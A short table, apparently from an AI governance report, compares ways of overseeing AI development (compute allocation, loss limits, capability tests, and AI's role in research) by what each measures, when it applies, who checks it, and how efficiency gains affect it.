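| Compute allocation | Share of chips used for capabilities research | Continuously, before and during training | Auditors with access to the logs and a full count of chips | Each permitted chip-hour produces more progress |
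| Loss limit | Error in predicting text | During pretraining | Evaluators with access to the model and a common test | The limit still applies, but developers reach it sooner and with fewer chips |
| Capability tests | What a model can do | Mostly after training | Testers with access to unreleased models | The tests still work, but more developers need testing |
| AI's role in research | How much AI speeds up AI research | Once a company uses its models for research | Embedded evaluators | Small experiments become more productive and harder to track |
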